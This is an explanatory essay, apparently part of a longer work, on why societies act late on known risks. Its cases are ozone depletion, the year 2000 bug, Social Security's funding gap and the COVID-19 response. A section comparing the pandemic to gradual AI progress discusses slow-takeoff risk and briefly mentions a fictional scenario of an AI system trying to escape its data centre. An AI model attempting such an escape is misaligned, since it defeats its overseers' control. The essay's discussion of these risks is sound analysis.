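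The stall since 2020 helps distinguish between the explanations. Solar and wind are now the cheapest sources of new electricity in most of the world and the public still favours action, so neither high costs nor indifference easily explains it. Climate Action Tracker attributes the stall to the growth of clean technology and the resistance of the fossil fuel industry cancelling each other out. Energy demand has also grown quickly, and the project, which is run by campaigners for the 1.5°C goal as well as analysts, may be too ready to blame the industry. But the American reversals protect coal plants from cheaper competitors, which is hard to explain without the industry's resistance.

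## Risks with a known remedy or deadline: the ozone layer, the year 2000 and pensions

The companies that made CFCs fought regulation too, but in March 1988, less than 14 years after the first clear warning, the largest of them promised to stop making them. Software engineers repaired most of the world's important computer systems before the year 2000. Yet the US Congress has known for three decades roughly when the main fund that pays Social Security pensions will run out, and it has passed no law to prevent that. In all three cases a remedy was available or a few years away, so they show more clearly than climate change does how governments behave when they can solve a problem.

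### From spray cans to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a short paper in *Nature* about what happens to CFCs after people release them. Manufacturers liked these gases for spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they do not burn, poison anyone or react with much. For the same reason, nothing in the lower air breaks them down, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains. They circulate for decades until they reach the upper stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

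Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then loses it to a loose oxygen atom, which leaves ordinary oxygen. Because the chlorine comes out unchanged, a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so less ozone would mean more cancer, though nobody had yet measured any loss.

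The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, four years after the paper, and many consumers had stopped buying them before that. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, because a hand pump or a cheap propellant such as butane works almost as well. Refrigerators and foam still needed CFCs, and world production began to grow again in the early 1980s. Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, largely gave up looking for substitutes.

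In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised the loss of ozone as a global problem (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2025). The convention called for research and cooperation but required no cuts, so it was a procedure on the four-level scale of response. Two months later three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. Satellite measurements soon showed that the thinning covered the whole continent.

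On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. It came into force in January 1989, between 14 and 15 years after the first warning, whereas the first binding international limits on greenhouse gases took 26 years.

When the negotiators signed, nobody knew what had caused the hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected changes in the winds or the Sun. Research aircraft were flying into the hole from southern Chile that month. Their measurements pointed strongly to chlorine, but became public two weeks after the signing. By the signing, nobody had shown a clear loss of ozone over the rest of the world either.

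Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions and acted on the theory alone. But they had all heard about the hole, and a focusing event that large probably influenced them. Still, they accepted costs before they had proof, even though the theory's predictions had been getting milder.

Halving CFC production would not have been enough, because chlorine would have kept building up. But the treaty lets its members tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds them all, without a new round of ratifications, and they did so repeatedly. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

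### Why the chemical industry gave way

A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter, but they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. In 1975 the company had promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. When a scientific panel reported in March 1988 that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, DuPont kept its promise. It also had a commercial reason to do so, because CFCs were an old product that other companies could also make, and a ban would create demand for substitutes that DuPont was better placed than most to develop.

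The remedy was therefore less complete in 1987 than people now remember. DuPont had said the year before that it could have CFC substitutes for refrigerators ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The treaty created that market, much as Germany's guaranteed prices did for solar panels, though customers hardly noticed the cost of the CFC substitutes.

Cost also explains why free-riding was less of a problem for the ozone layer than it has been for the climate. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that by the same estimates the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by acting alone, or some $65 for every dollar spent. The agency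 counted lives saved as late as 2165, so its estimate could be far off, but the country would still have come out well ahead if the benefits had been overstated tenfold. The United States therefore had a reason to act alone, unlike the invented town, whose walls mostly protected its neighbours.

Developing countries had less to gain from the treaty, since they used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators. It offered them later deadlines and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund that rich countries pay for. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new contributions. The new contributions come to $120 million a year, about 1% of the extra $10.5 billion a year that the World Bank and the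 WHO wanted for pandemics.

### A slow recovery

According to the Secretariat, members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that the treaty controls. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because the CFCs already in the air break down slowly. The most recent full assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. NASA now puts the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. The full text of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year.

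The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress, because it depends on the weather. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades. An unusually strong ring of polar winds then made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that the 2026 hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did at their peak in 2000.

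A better reason to worry is that the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline. Instead, the use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Hale's term "institutional lag" fits this exemption well. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that leaks at the current rate could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. The exemption is part of the reason that the expected recovery date has moved back. In 2006, scientists expected ozone-destroying chlorine to return to its pre-1980 level in 2049, but by 2022 they expected this to happen in 2066, according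 to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*.

The world acted too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, which had opened by the early 1980s, but early enough to prevent a far greater loss of ozone. Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the planet's ozone would be gone by 2065.

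### Two missing digits

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive and they did not expect their programs to last until 2000. Subtracting two-digit years gives the right answer only when both years are in the same century. For someone born in 1935, a program would calculate an age of 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. It might then stop a pension, reject an insurance claim or crash.

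Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, described the problem in print in 1971 and again in 1979, with little effect. The Social Security Administration, which pays American state pensions, was one of the first large organisations to act, starting repairs in 1989. Most big companies started between about 1995 and 1997. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, and that October Congress voted $3.35 billion in emergency money.

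The US Department of Commerce put total American spending on the year 2000 problem at about $100 billion, and estimates for the whole world usually run from $300 billion to $600 billion. These figures are rough, partly because many firms replaced computers they would soon have replaced anyway. Some engineers rewrote every date with a four-digit year. Others had programs read low two-digit years as 2000 or later, which was quicker but only postponed the problem. Programs that read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 began to fail in January 2020.

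Warning time was about 29 years, counting from Bemer's article, and most organisations let about 25 of them pass before starting repairs. The remaining four or so were enough because a large company could repair its systems in three or four years. A long response lag does little harm if the build time is short and everybody knows the date. Managers could count back from 1 January 2000 to see when they had to start.

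Companies had good reason to fix their computers before 2000, since a bank that could not calculate interest would lose customers. Bank regulators and auditors pressed those that were slow. The repairs required no treaty, although banks and telephone companies had to test their connections with one another.

### Whether the repairs were worth it

Very little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. American intelligence agencies lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of the risk of Down's syndrome before staff noticed in May 2000. But there were no long power cuts or bank failures, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

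The best evidence for critics of the year 2000 spending is that countries that did little also had little trouble. Italy started late, and Russia spent so little that the US State Department offered to fly home non-essential embassy staff and their families. Many small American firms did nothing. Quiggin (2005) argued in *The Y2K Scare* that much of the money was wasted and that organisations could have waited for most of their less important systems to fail before repairing them.

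Italy probably avoided trouble despite preparing little because its banks and telephone companies used much the same equipment and software as everyone else, and the suppliers had already corrected it for their American and British customers. By 1999 latecomers could also learn from others which fears were groundless, such as the fear that microchips would stop lifts. A common explanation, that the unprepared countries depended less on old software, may be true of Russia but hardly applies to Italy. If the suppliers' corrections did protect Italy, its good luck shows that the repairs were necessary, but not that every country had to make its own.

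The value of early repair also varies greatly between programs. Suppose that a repair costs $10,000 in advance or $15,000 in a hurry after a failure, and that each program has a one in five chance of failing. If a program prints address labels, a failure might cost another $2,000 in lost work. Waiting costs an average of 0.2 × $17,000 = $3,400, so the firm should wait. If the program runs a large payroll and a failure would cost another $500,000, waiting costs an average of 0.2 × $515,000 = $103,000, so the firm should repair it early. Waiting was somewhat riskier than these sums imply, because the failures would all have come at once and there would not have been enough engineers to fix them.

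Quiggin is therefore probably right about a good part of the spending, but wrong if the argument extends to the big payment and record systems, where testers found real errors that would have stopped the work. Nobody can say how much of the spending falls into each category. The public saw only that nothing happened, as it does when prevention succeeds.

### A pension fund with a published end date

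The Social Security Administration began repairing its computers about a decade before the year 2000 deadline, but it can't fix its finances itself because only Congress can change taxes and benefits. Payroll taxes pay for most American state pensions, and a trust fund covers the difference when benefits exceed income. If the fund runs out, the law allows the agency to pay only what comes in, so pensions fall automatically.

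The US Social Security system nearly missed pension payments in 1983. Congress had raised taxes in 1977, and President Carter said the increase would keep the system sound until 2030, but high inflation and unemployment drained the retirement fund within five years. When President Reagan proposed cutting benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate rejected this 96 to 0. In November 1982 the fund began borrowing from the disability and hospital insurance funds, and officials expected to miss payments from July 1983. Reagan signed a reform on 20 April, less than three months before payments would have been missed.

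The reform came late, but it also addressed the long term. It delayed a rise in benefits, brought forward tax increases and raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67 in steps. The first people affected by the higher retirement age turned 62 in 2000, so they had 17 years' notice.

Since 1994, every annual report by the Social Security trustees has predicted that the combined retirement and disability funds will run out between 2029 and 2042. The Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) puts the date in the third quarter of 2034, when income would cover 83 per cent of benefits. The two funds are legally separate, however, and the retirement fund alone will run out in the last quarter of 2032, when income would cover 78 per cent of its benefits. Someone with a pension of $2,000 a month would then lose $440 a month.

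The combined funds have paid out more than they receive from taxes since 2010, and their reserves have fallen since peaking at $2.91 trillion in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). Over the next 75 years the shortfall averages 4.42 per cent of taxable pay. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, says in its *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) that this is the largest gap in nearly half a century and 2.3 times the one projected in 2010. The reformers of 1983 faced a gap of about 1.8 per cent.

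Congress has recently made the problem worse. A law in January 2025 raised pensions for retired public employees who also have a pension from work outside the system. A tax law in July 2025 reduced the income tax that pensioners pay on their benefits, and some of that tax goes to the funds. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) lists the July law among the causes of the wider gap, though lower expected birth rates contributed most. The trustees who signed the report urge Congress to act in good time. They all serve in the administration that championed the July law. Two seats for trustees from outside the government have been empty since July 2015.

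When the disability fund ran low in the past, Congress let it borrow from the retirement fund or diverted payroll tax to it (National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, *Highlights of the 2026 Report*, 2026). This time the retirement fund is running short, and the disability fund is too small to help for long. Pooling the two would delay the shortfall by less than two years.

It is too late for Congress to protect the retirement fund by raising the retirement age with long notice. If it acted today and gave the same 17 years' notice, the change would begin in 2043, eleven years after the fund runs out. Congress can still raise taxes or cut benefits quickly, and it could also borrow to pay pensions in full, which would take one vote. This is probably why the date worries legislators so little. Those who act first have to say who will pay, while those who wait can hope for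 a better bargain or for someone else to be in office. The senators elected last month have less reason to hope for a successor to handle it, because their terms run until January 2033, after the fund runs out.

### What separates the three cases

| | Ozone layer | Year 2000 problem | Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date known? | No | Yes, to the second | Yes, to within a few years |
| Remedy known? | For spray cans at once; for refrigerators, about five years away | Yes | Yes |
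| Who pays | Producers and their customers, with aid for poorer countries | The owner of each system | Workers, pensioners or other taxpayers |
| Number of actors | A couple of dozen producers and, in the end, every government | Millions of organisations | Congress and the president |
| Visible harm before action | None before the US ban; the ozone hole before the treaty | Errors in tests and a few early failures | None: pensions arrive in full until the fund is empty |
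| Response lag | 4 years to the US ban, over 14 to a treaty in force | 18 years for an early starter, about 25 for most | 32 years since 1994, and not over |
| Result | Too late to prevent the hole, in time to prevent a much larger loss | Few failures, at a cost that was probably too high | Rescue in 1983 with under three months to spare; no reform since |

A known date is neither sufficient nor necessary for early action. Congress has a deadline on pensions and has not acted, while the ozone negotiators acted early without one. A small number of actors doesn't explain the results either, since millions of organisations separately repaired their software for the year 2000 and a single legislature has failed to agree on pensions.

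The row on who pays offers a better explanation. The ozone treaty cost its main backers little compared with what it saved them, and a company that repaired its software was protecting itself. But a pension reform mostly moves money from some people to others. Acting early makes the losses smaller and spreads them more fairly, but some people still lose, and they know who they are. Climate policy has the same difficulty wherever it threatens coal and oil companies.

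Another possible explanation is that people act early when they know they cannot act late. A legislature can rescue a pension fund in its last week, and Congress left it nearly that late in 1983, but nobody could have repaired a bank's software in the last week of 1999 or taken CFCs back out of the stratosphere. This explanation and the one about cost predict the same results in all three cases, so these cases are not enough to choose between them.

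Three cases are too few to settle much. Even if each of the five conditions in the table could only be present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and three cases cover at most three of them. The ozone and year 2000 cases are also famous partly because they went well, so they may not be typical.

A fourth case counts against both explanations. Canada's chief actuary warned in 1995 that the country's public pension fund would be empty by 2015. Within two years, federal and provincial ministers agreed to raise contributions from about 6 per cent of covered pay to 9.9 per cent by 2003. They did so even though workers could see how much they would lose, the government could have waited another decade, and the change needed the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces.

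## Strong reactions that come late, and when they are enough

Canadian ministers repaired their pension fund almost two decades before it would have run out. In early 2020, most governments let several weeks of warnings about a new coronavirus pass, then within days closed schools, shops and offices on a scale few people had thought possible. If societies reliably react this strongly, even when they react late, then a long delay does less harm than a simple calculation of preparation time would suggest, and many forecasts of disaster are too gloomy.

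### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016) argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people who predict the future often underestimate how much others will do to avert a disaster. He called this sleepwalk bias because such predictions assume people will walk into danger as if asleep. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, and later forecasters expected the world to run short of natural resources.

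Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. If a river is rising steadily, for example, it is fairly easy to project the year it will flood a town, but much harder to predict what the council will do before then.

Forecasters also mix up predictions and warnings. A prediction is what the forecaster expects to happen, while a warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. "The town will flood in 20 years" could be either. If it is a warning, people who treat it as a prediction will be too pessimistic.

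Forecasters may even have a reason to blur the two. People expect someone to act, so a warning about what happens if nobody does is not very frightening. A flat prediction of disaster is more frightening, so it may prevent the disaster. Suppose the town has an 80 per cent chance of a serious flood if the council does nothing, and each percentage point in the published forecast frightens the council into removing 0.6 percentage points of that risk. A forecast of 80 per cent then lowers the risk to 80 − 0.6 × 80 = 32 per cent, and the forecaster looks like an alarmist. A reassuring forecast of 10 per cent lowers it only to 74 per cent.

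*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, recommends conditional forecasts instead, one for what happens if nobody acts and others for particular responses. A reader of the essay pointed out that a single forecast can often still be accurate. In this example, a forecast of 50 per cent would be, because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50. But to find that number, the forecaster has to know how strongly the council will respond, which Schubert thinks people misjudge. Conditional forecasts at least let engineers answer the question about the river without guessing what the council will do.

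Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist, made a much stronger claim in an interview described in *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*. He said that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed", and expected advanced AI to turn out all right for this reason. Schubert explicitly rejected this version and claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. If forecasters give each of a set of disasters a 60 per cent chance and 40 per cent of them happen, Adams's claim is badly wrong even though Schubert's is right. Schubert also allowed that other errors might outweigh sleepwalk bias and leave people too optimistic overall.

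He thought sleepwalking was most likely when a danger arrives too fast for anyone to react, when it is hard to observe, or when voters have more immediate concerns. He thought it was also more likely when there is conflict or free-riding, or when a problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought. He listed artificial general intelligence as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. He guessed that forecasters distinguish too little between dangers that meet these conditions and those that don't.

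### What surprised forecasters in 2020

Martin (2020), in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, reached a similar view from the first months of the pandemic. "X-risks" are existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Martin found that governments had planned as badly as he expected, but he was surprised by how forcefully they and their citizens reacted once the danger was close. He called this reaction the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, after a joke phrase in a Terry Pratchett novel meaning "we who are about to die don't want to". The effect requires no foresight, and Martin did not expect it to last once the threat receded.

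His evidence was a set of forecasts that had proved too pessimistic. On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai, a well-known contributor to the forum where Martin was writing, predicted that the virus would infect half the world and kill between 190 and 760 million people. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson doubted that governments could suppress the virus by copying a few features of China's policy, but New Zealand and Germany did so within two months. According to Martin, behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough, but most people did.

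He also looked at the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Without any response, the new virus had an R of 3 or 4. In the United States, where the response was poorly coordinated, R stayed close to 1 for months. European lockdowns lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and in Wuhan it fell to 0.4.

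The final death toll supports Martin, though less strongly than it first seems. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than would normally have died, about three times the 7.0 million deaths that countries reported as COVID-19. Wei Dai's lowest figure was almost 9 times WHO's estimate, and the highest was 34 times.

Much of that error came from overestimating the death rate, not from how people reacted. Half the world was about 3.9 billion people, so the forecast implied that 5 to 20 per cent of infected people would die. Early data had suggested that 10 to 20 per cent would need hospital treatment. Martin later put the British figure at 2.3 per cent, and thought that about 2 per cent of infected people would have died if hospitals had been unable to cope. At that rate, the forecast falls from at least 190 million deaths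 to 78 million, so the reaction can account for at most the remaining fall to 22 million.

The reaction did not stop the virus from reaching half the world, either. The COVID-19 Cumulative Infection Collaborators (2022), in *The Lancet*, estimated that 44 per cent of people had caught it by November 2021, and the Omicron variant then infected many more. Staying at home mostly postponed infections, which saved many lives because hospitals kept working and vaccines arrived in the meantime. Those vaccines depended on research from long before the pandemic.

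Forecasters who expected a strong reaction made the opposite mistake. Martin noted approvingly that the best of them consistently predicted fewer than 10 million deaths. That was right for reported deaths, but the true toll was more than twice as high.

For a late reaction to make up for poor preparation, three things have to be true:

1. People react strongly once a danger is plainly visible.
2. They react in time.
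3. What they can still do at that point works.

Most of Martin's evidence concerns the first.

### Whether people react

*Data-Driven Modeling Reveals the Impact of Stay-at-Home Orders on Human Mobility* (2020) found that Americans were already keeping their distance when state governors issued their orders. *Observed mobility behavior data reveal social distancing inertia* (2020) found that the share of people staying at home was only 4.3 percentage points higher in the week after an order than in the week before. By then, most people who were able and willing to stay at home were probably doing so. The trend levelled off after about two weeks, even though cases kept rising.

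Voluntary caution also weakened over time. In Seoul, which had no strict lockdown, subway use fell by 40.8 per cent at the first peak of infections but by only 20.9 per cent at the second, according to *Running the COVID-19 marathon* (2020). People may have grown tired of taking precautions, or they may no longer have seen travelling less as their main protection.

Martin thought that such behaviour explained why the American R stayed so close to 1. Frightened people stay at home when cases rise, which lowers R, and go out again when cases drop, which raises it. These reactions keep pushing R back towards 1, the value at which cases hold steady. Manrubia and Zanette (2021), in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, built a model in which people adjust the risks they take to the danger they perceive. In the model, successive waves of infection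 brought R to 1 without any government orders. This shows that caution could hold R near 1, but it doesn't prove that caution alone explains the American figures, because growing immunity also lowers R.

An R of 1 also means only that the number of infections is steady, which could mean 10 deaths a day or 1,000, depending on how much danger people will tolerate before they stay at home. A thousand deaths a day is 365,000 a year, close to what the United States recorded in 2020. In this sense the reaction worked as Martin described, but the country still had one of the world's worst death tolls.

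### Whether they react in time

Martin tested the limits of the argument by imagining less and more contagious viruses. If each infected person had initially infected only 1.5 or 2 others, the measures of March 2020 would have worked perfectly, even though governments had been idle three weeks earlier. If each had infected 8 others, the same measures would clearly have failed.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose R starts at 3, voluntary caution cuts it to 1, and a European lockdown cuts it to 0.7. Caution then prevents two-thirds of infections, and a lockdown prevents about 77 per cent. The table applies the same cuts to his imaginary viruses.

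| Reaction | R for a mild spreader | R for the 2020 virus | R for a very contagious virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Voluntary caution | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| European lockdown | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

People would probably be more careful with a more contagious virus, but they would have to prevent seven in every eight infections just to keep case numbers steady. Omicron later came close to a real test of this. China had contained earlier variants with harsh lockdowns, but gave up trying to contain Omicron in December 2022.

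A more contagious virus also leaves less time. While nothing slows an epidemic, the number of infections grows during any delay by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

A 21-day delay multiplies cases by 2^(21/3) = 2⁷ = 128 if they double every 3 days, but only by 2 if they double every 21 days.

| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
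| 7 days | 5 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 21 days | 128 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| 42 days | 16,384 times | 64 times | 4 times |

A six-week delay is therefore disastrous for one danger and tolerable for another. The formula assumes steady exponential growth, so it does not fit dangers such as carbon dioxide, whose harm builds up much more evenly.

The spring of 2020 was near the bad end of the table. *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* found that European epidemics doubled in as little as 3 days, and that an average of 9 days passed between a country's first death and its lockdown. Daily deaths could grow about tenfold in that time. In Italy, newly diagnosed cases began to fall an average of 21 days after the national lockdown, according to *Effect of timing of implementation of containment measures on Covid-19 epidemic*. Infections must have peaked earlier,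 because people take days to fall ill and get a test result, but during those weeks nobody could be sure that the measures were working. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) described both difficulties in the subtitle of *Challenges in control of Covid-19* as "short doubling time and long delay to effect of interventions".

Researchers have estimated the effect of the delay by modelling an earlier lockdown. If a lockdown stops nearly all new infections, starting it one doubling time sooner halves the number of people who ever catch the virus, and so halves the deaths. *COVID‐19 pandemic‐related lockdown* explains this reasoning and finds that a delay of about seven and a half days doubled a country's expected deaths.

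Estimates for single countries vary. *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* calculated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 60 per cent of Italy's cases and 12,800 deaths, or 44 per cent of the total. In England, it would have prevented nearly three-quarters of the more serious cases and about 21,000 hospital deaths, according to *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. By these estimates, a week's delay multiplied cases by about 2.5 in Italy and nearly 4 in England, implying doubling times of roughly 5 and 3.5 days. Both estimates come from models of a hypothetical earlier lockdown, and they depend on how fast infections would have slowed anyway as people grew cautious.

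The English estimate also shows that a late reaction has to last longer. England's lockdown took 69 days to bring new cases down to a level it would have reached in 35 days if it had started a week earlier. Each day of delay added about five days of lockdown, because cases had been doubling every 3.5 days but then took about 17 days to halve.

### Whether the reaction works

A reader of Martin's essay raised probably the best objection to applying it more widely, which is that staying at home protects the person who does it as well as other people. People had a reason to avoid crowded trains even if they weren't public-spirited and no treaty was in place. Cuts in emissions, by contrast, mostly benefit other people. The objection also fits the timing, since in January and February, when action would have been least disruptive, few people outside Asia were in personal danger and few governments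 did much.

People also had daily figures for cases and deaths, and could see their caution take effect within weeks. Martin recognised that the thermostat depends on this kind of information, which earlier societies lacked. A country that cuts its emissions will not see the climate respond for decades, and even then it won't be able to tell how much difference its own cuts made.

The remedy was also available at once, since people can start staying at home within a day. A town can pile up sandbags in a day or two, but it cannot wait until the river is rising to build a flood barrier that takes 15 years. A late reaction can be enough only if the remedy can be built quickly, as it could for the year 2000 problem.

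The sinking of the *Titanic*, which one of Schubert's readers offered as a counterexample, shows how much depends on earlier preparation. The ship took more than two and a half hours to sink. It carried about 2,200 people but had lifeboat places for only 1,178, and about 700 survived. A better reaction that night could have filled most of the roughly 470 unused places, but about 1,000 people would still have had no place in a lifeboat, because the owners had decided years earlier how many boats to carry.

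A strong reaction can also be the danger. The First World War broke out after a crisis of more than a month. European leaders reacted in July 1914 by mobilising their armies, and each mobilisation gave the next government a reason to do the same.

### The comparison with gradual AI progress

Martin thought that the arrival of advanced AI might follow a similar course if it took a couple of years. Nobody would learn much from small accidents, and most people would ignore the experts. Then, for no obvious reason, everyone would panic, and governments would ban or restrict AI development just before the crisis, or just too late. A reader doubted that even a timely ban would help for more than a few years, because developers keep finding better algorithms, which would let them build dangerous systems despite the restrictions.

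The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna drew a more pessimistic lesson from the pandemic. Her *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) considered a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy gradually. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than recent growth. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, while at the 3 per cent or so of recent decades it takes more than twenty years.

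Krakovna argued from the COVID-19 pandemic that, without more competent institutions, a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. Many people expect a slow takeoff to be safer because society could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. The pandemic had offered all three advantages, she argued, and most institutions had wasted them. They had learned from SARS but did not adapt those lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China, and most did neither. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed it as no worse than flu.

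Other AI researchers replied that COVID-19 spread too fast to be a good comparison. Most governments took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus whose cases doubled every few days but would be quick for a danger that grew over several years. The researchers also argued that the pandemic caused problems that recent epidemics had not, such as a worldwide shortage of supplies, whereas the underlying causes of dangerous behaviour in AI may stay much the same as systems become more powerful. Developers could then study those causes early and, unlike with a virus, hold back a system that showed them.

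The argument from novelty is weak, because experts had foreseen many of the pandemic's problems and the United States had been short of masks since 2009. The argument from speed is better, but Krakovna had a good answer to it. She suggested that the weeks of early 2020 resemble an AI takeoff that lasts months, while a slower takeoff is more like the years before 2020, when governments had repeated warnings and plenty of time but still prepared poorly. The two months also reflect how fast governments used powers they already had, whereas new binding rules took them more than five years.

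In a later note, Krakovna found some signs that governments had learned. They generally responded faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus, though Britain and Canada banned travel only after Omicron was spreading at home. Institutions may therefore improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles the previous one.

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether AI would produce a warning that people recognise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm", an event that makes it socially acceptable for everybody to act at once. Krakovna expected this to hold even if progress were gradual. Schubert disputed a similar assumption in a fictional scenario where the public soon forgets an AI system's attempt to escape its data centre, much as it forgets an oil spill. He replied that people understand oil spills, but that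 harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would make them fear worse to come. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) quotes this reply and criticises "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". If Schubert is right, people would react to a visible AI accident, but he did not claim that they would react in time or choose a response that works.

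### Averted disasters and false alarms

Nobody knows how often societies fail to act on real dangers, because nobody has a fair sample of warnings. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 40 are false alarms and 60 concern real dangers, and people avert 30 of those 60. They have averted half of the real dangers. But a historian who studies only the 30 disasters will find an ignored warning behind each and conclude that societies never act in time, while an optimist who counts the 70 disasters that didn't happen will conclude that they nearly always do.

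Adams made the optimist's mistake of counting false alarms as disasters averted. His examples of disasters that humanity avoided included mass famine, the exhaustion of oil and the collapse of the American economy under its debts. A reader of Schubert's essay asked how many such predicted disasters had been coming at all. False alarms and successful prevention are easy to confuse, as they were after the year 2000 repairs. It can also be hard to say whether people averted a disaster in time. Adams's critics offered tobacco, overfishing and the Atlantic slave trade as counterexamples, then argued about what date to measure from and how much harm counts as failure. The ozone treaty is also hard to classify, because it came too late for the Antarctic but not for the rest of the world.

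The best-known collection of warnings, the two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings*, leans towards the historian's mistake. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of the cases in it are real hazards on which authorities failed to act. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

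For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves. Their chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* (2013) reviews 88 alleged false alarms, which they found mostly in books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence, meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed:

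- the swine flu that American officials feared in 1976;
- the sweetener saccharin;
- the irradiation of food;
- a disease of maize called Southern corn leaf blight.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precautions. False alarms can still do harm. The American response to swine flu in 1976 led to some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks.

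Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier version of the study used criteria that labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. If so, the study might find few false alarms even if there were many. The large number of unsettled cases makes this criticism hard to dismiss. Among the settled cases alone, there are roughly 29 real risks and 4 false alarms, or about one false alarm in eight.

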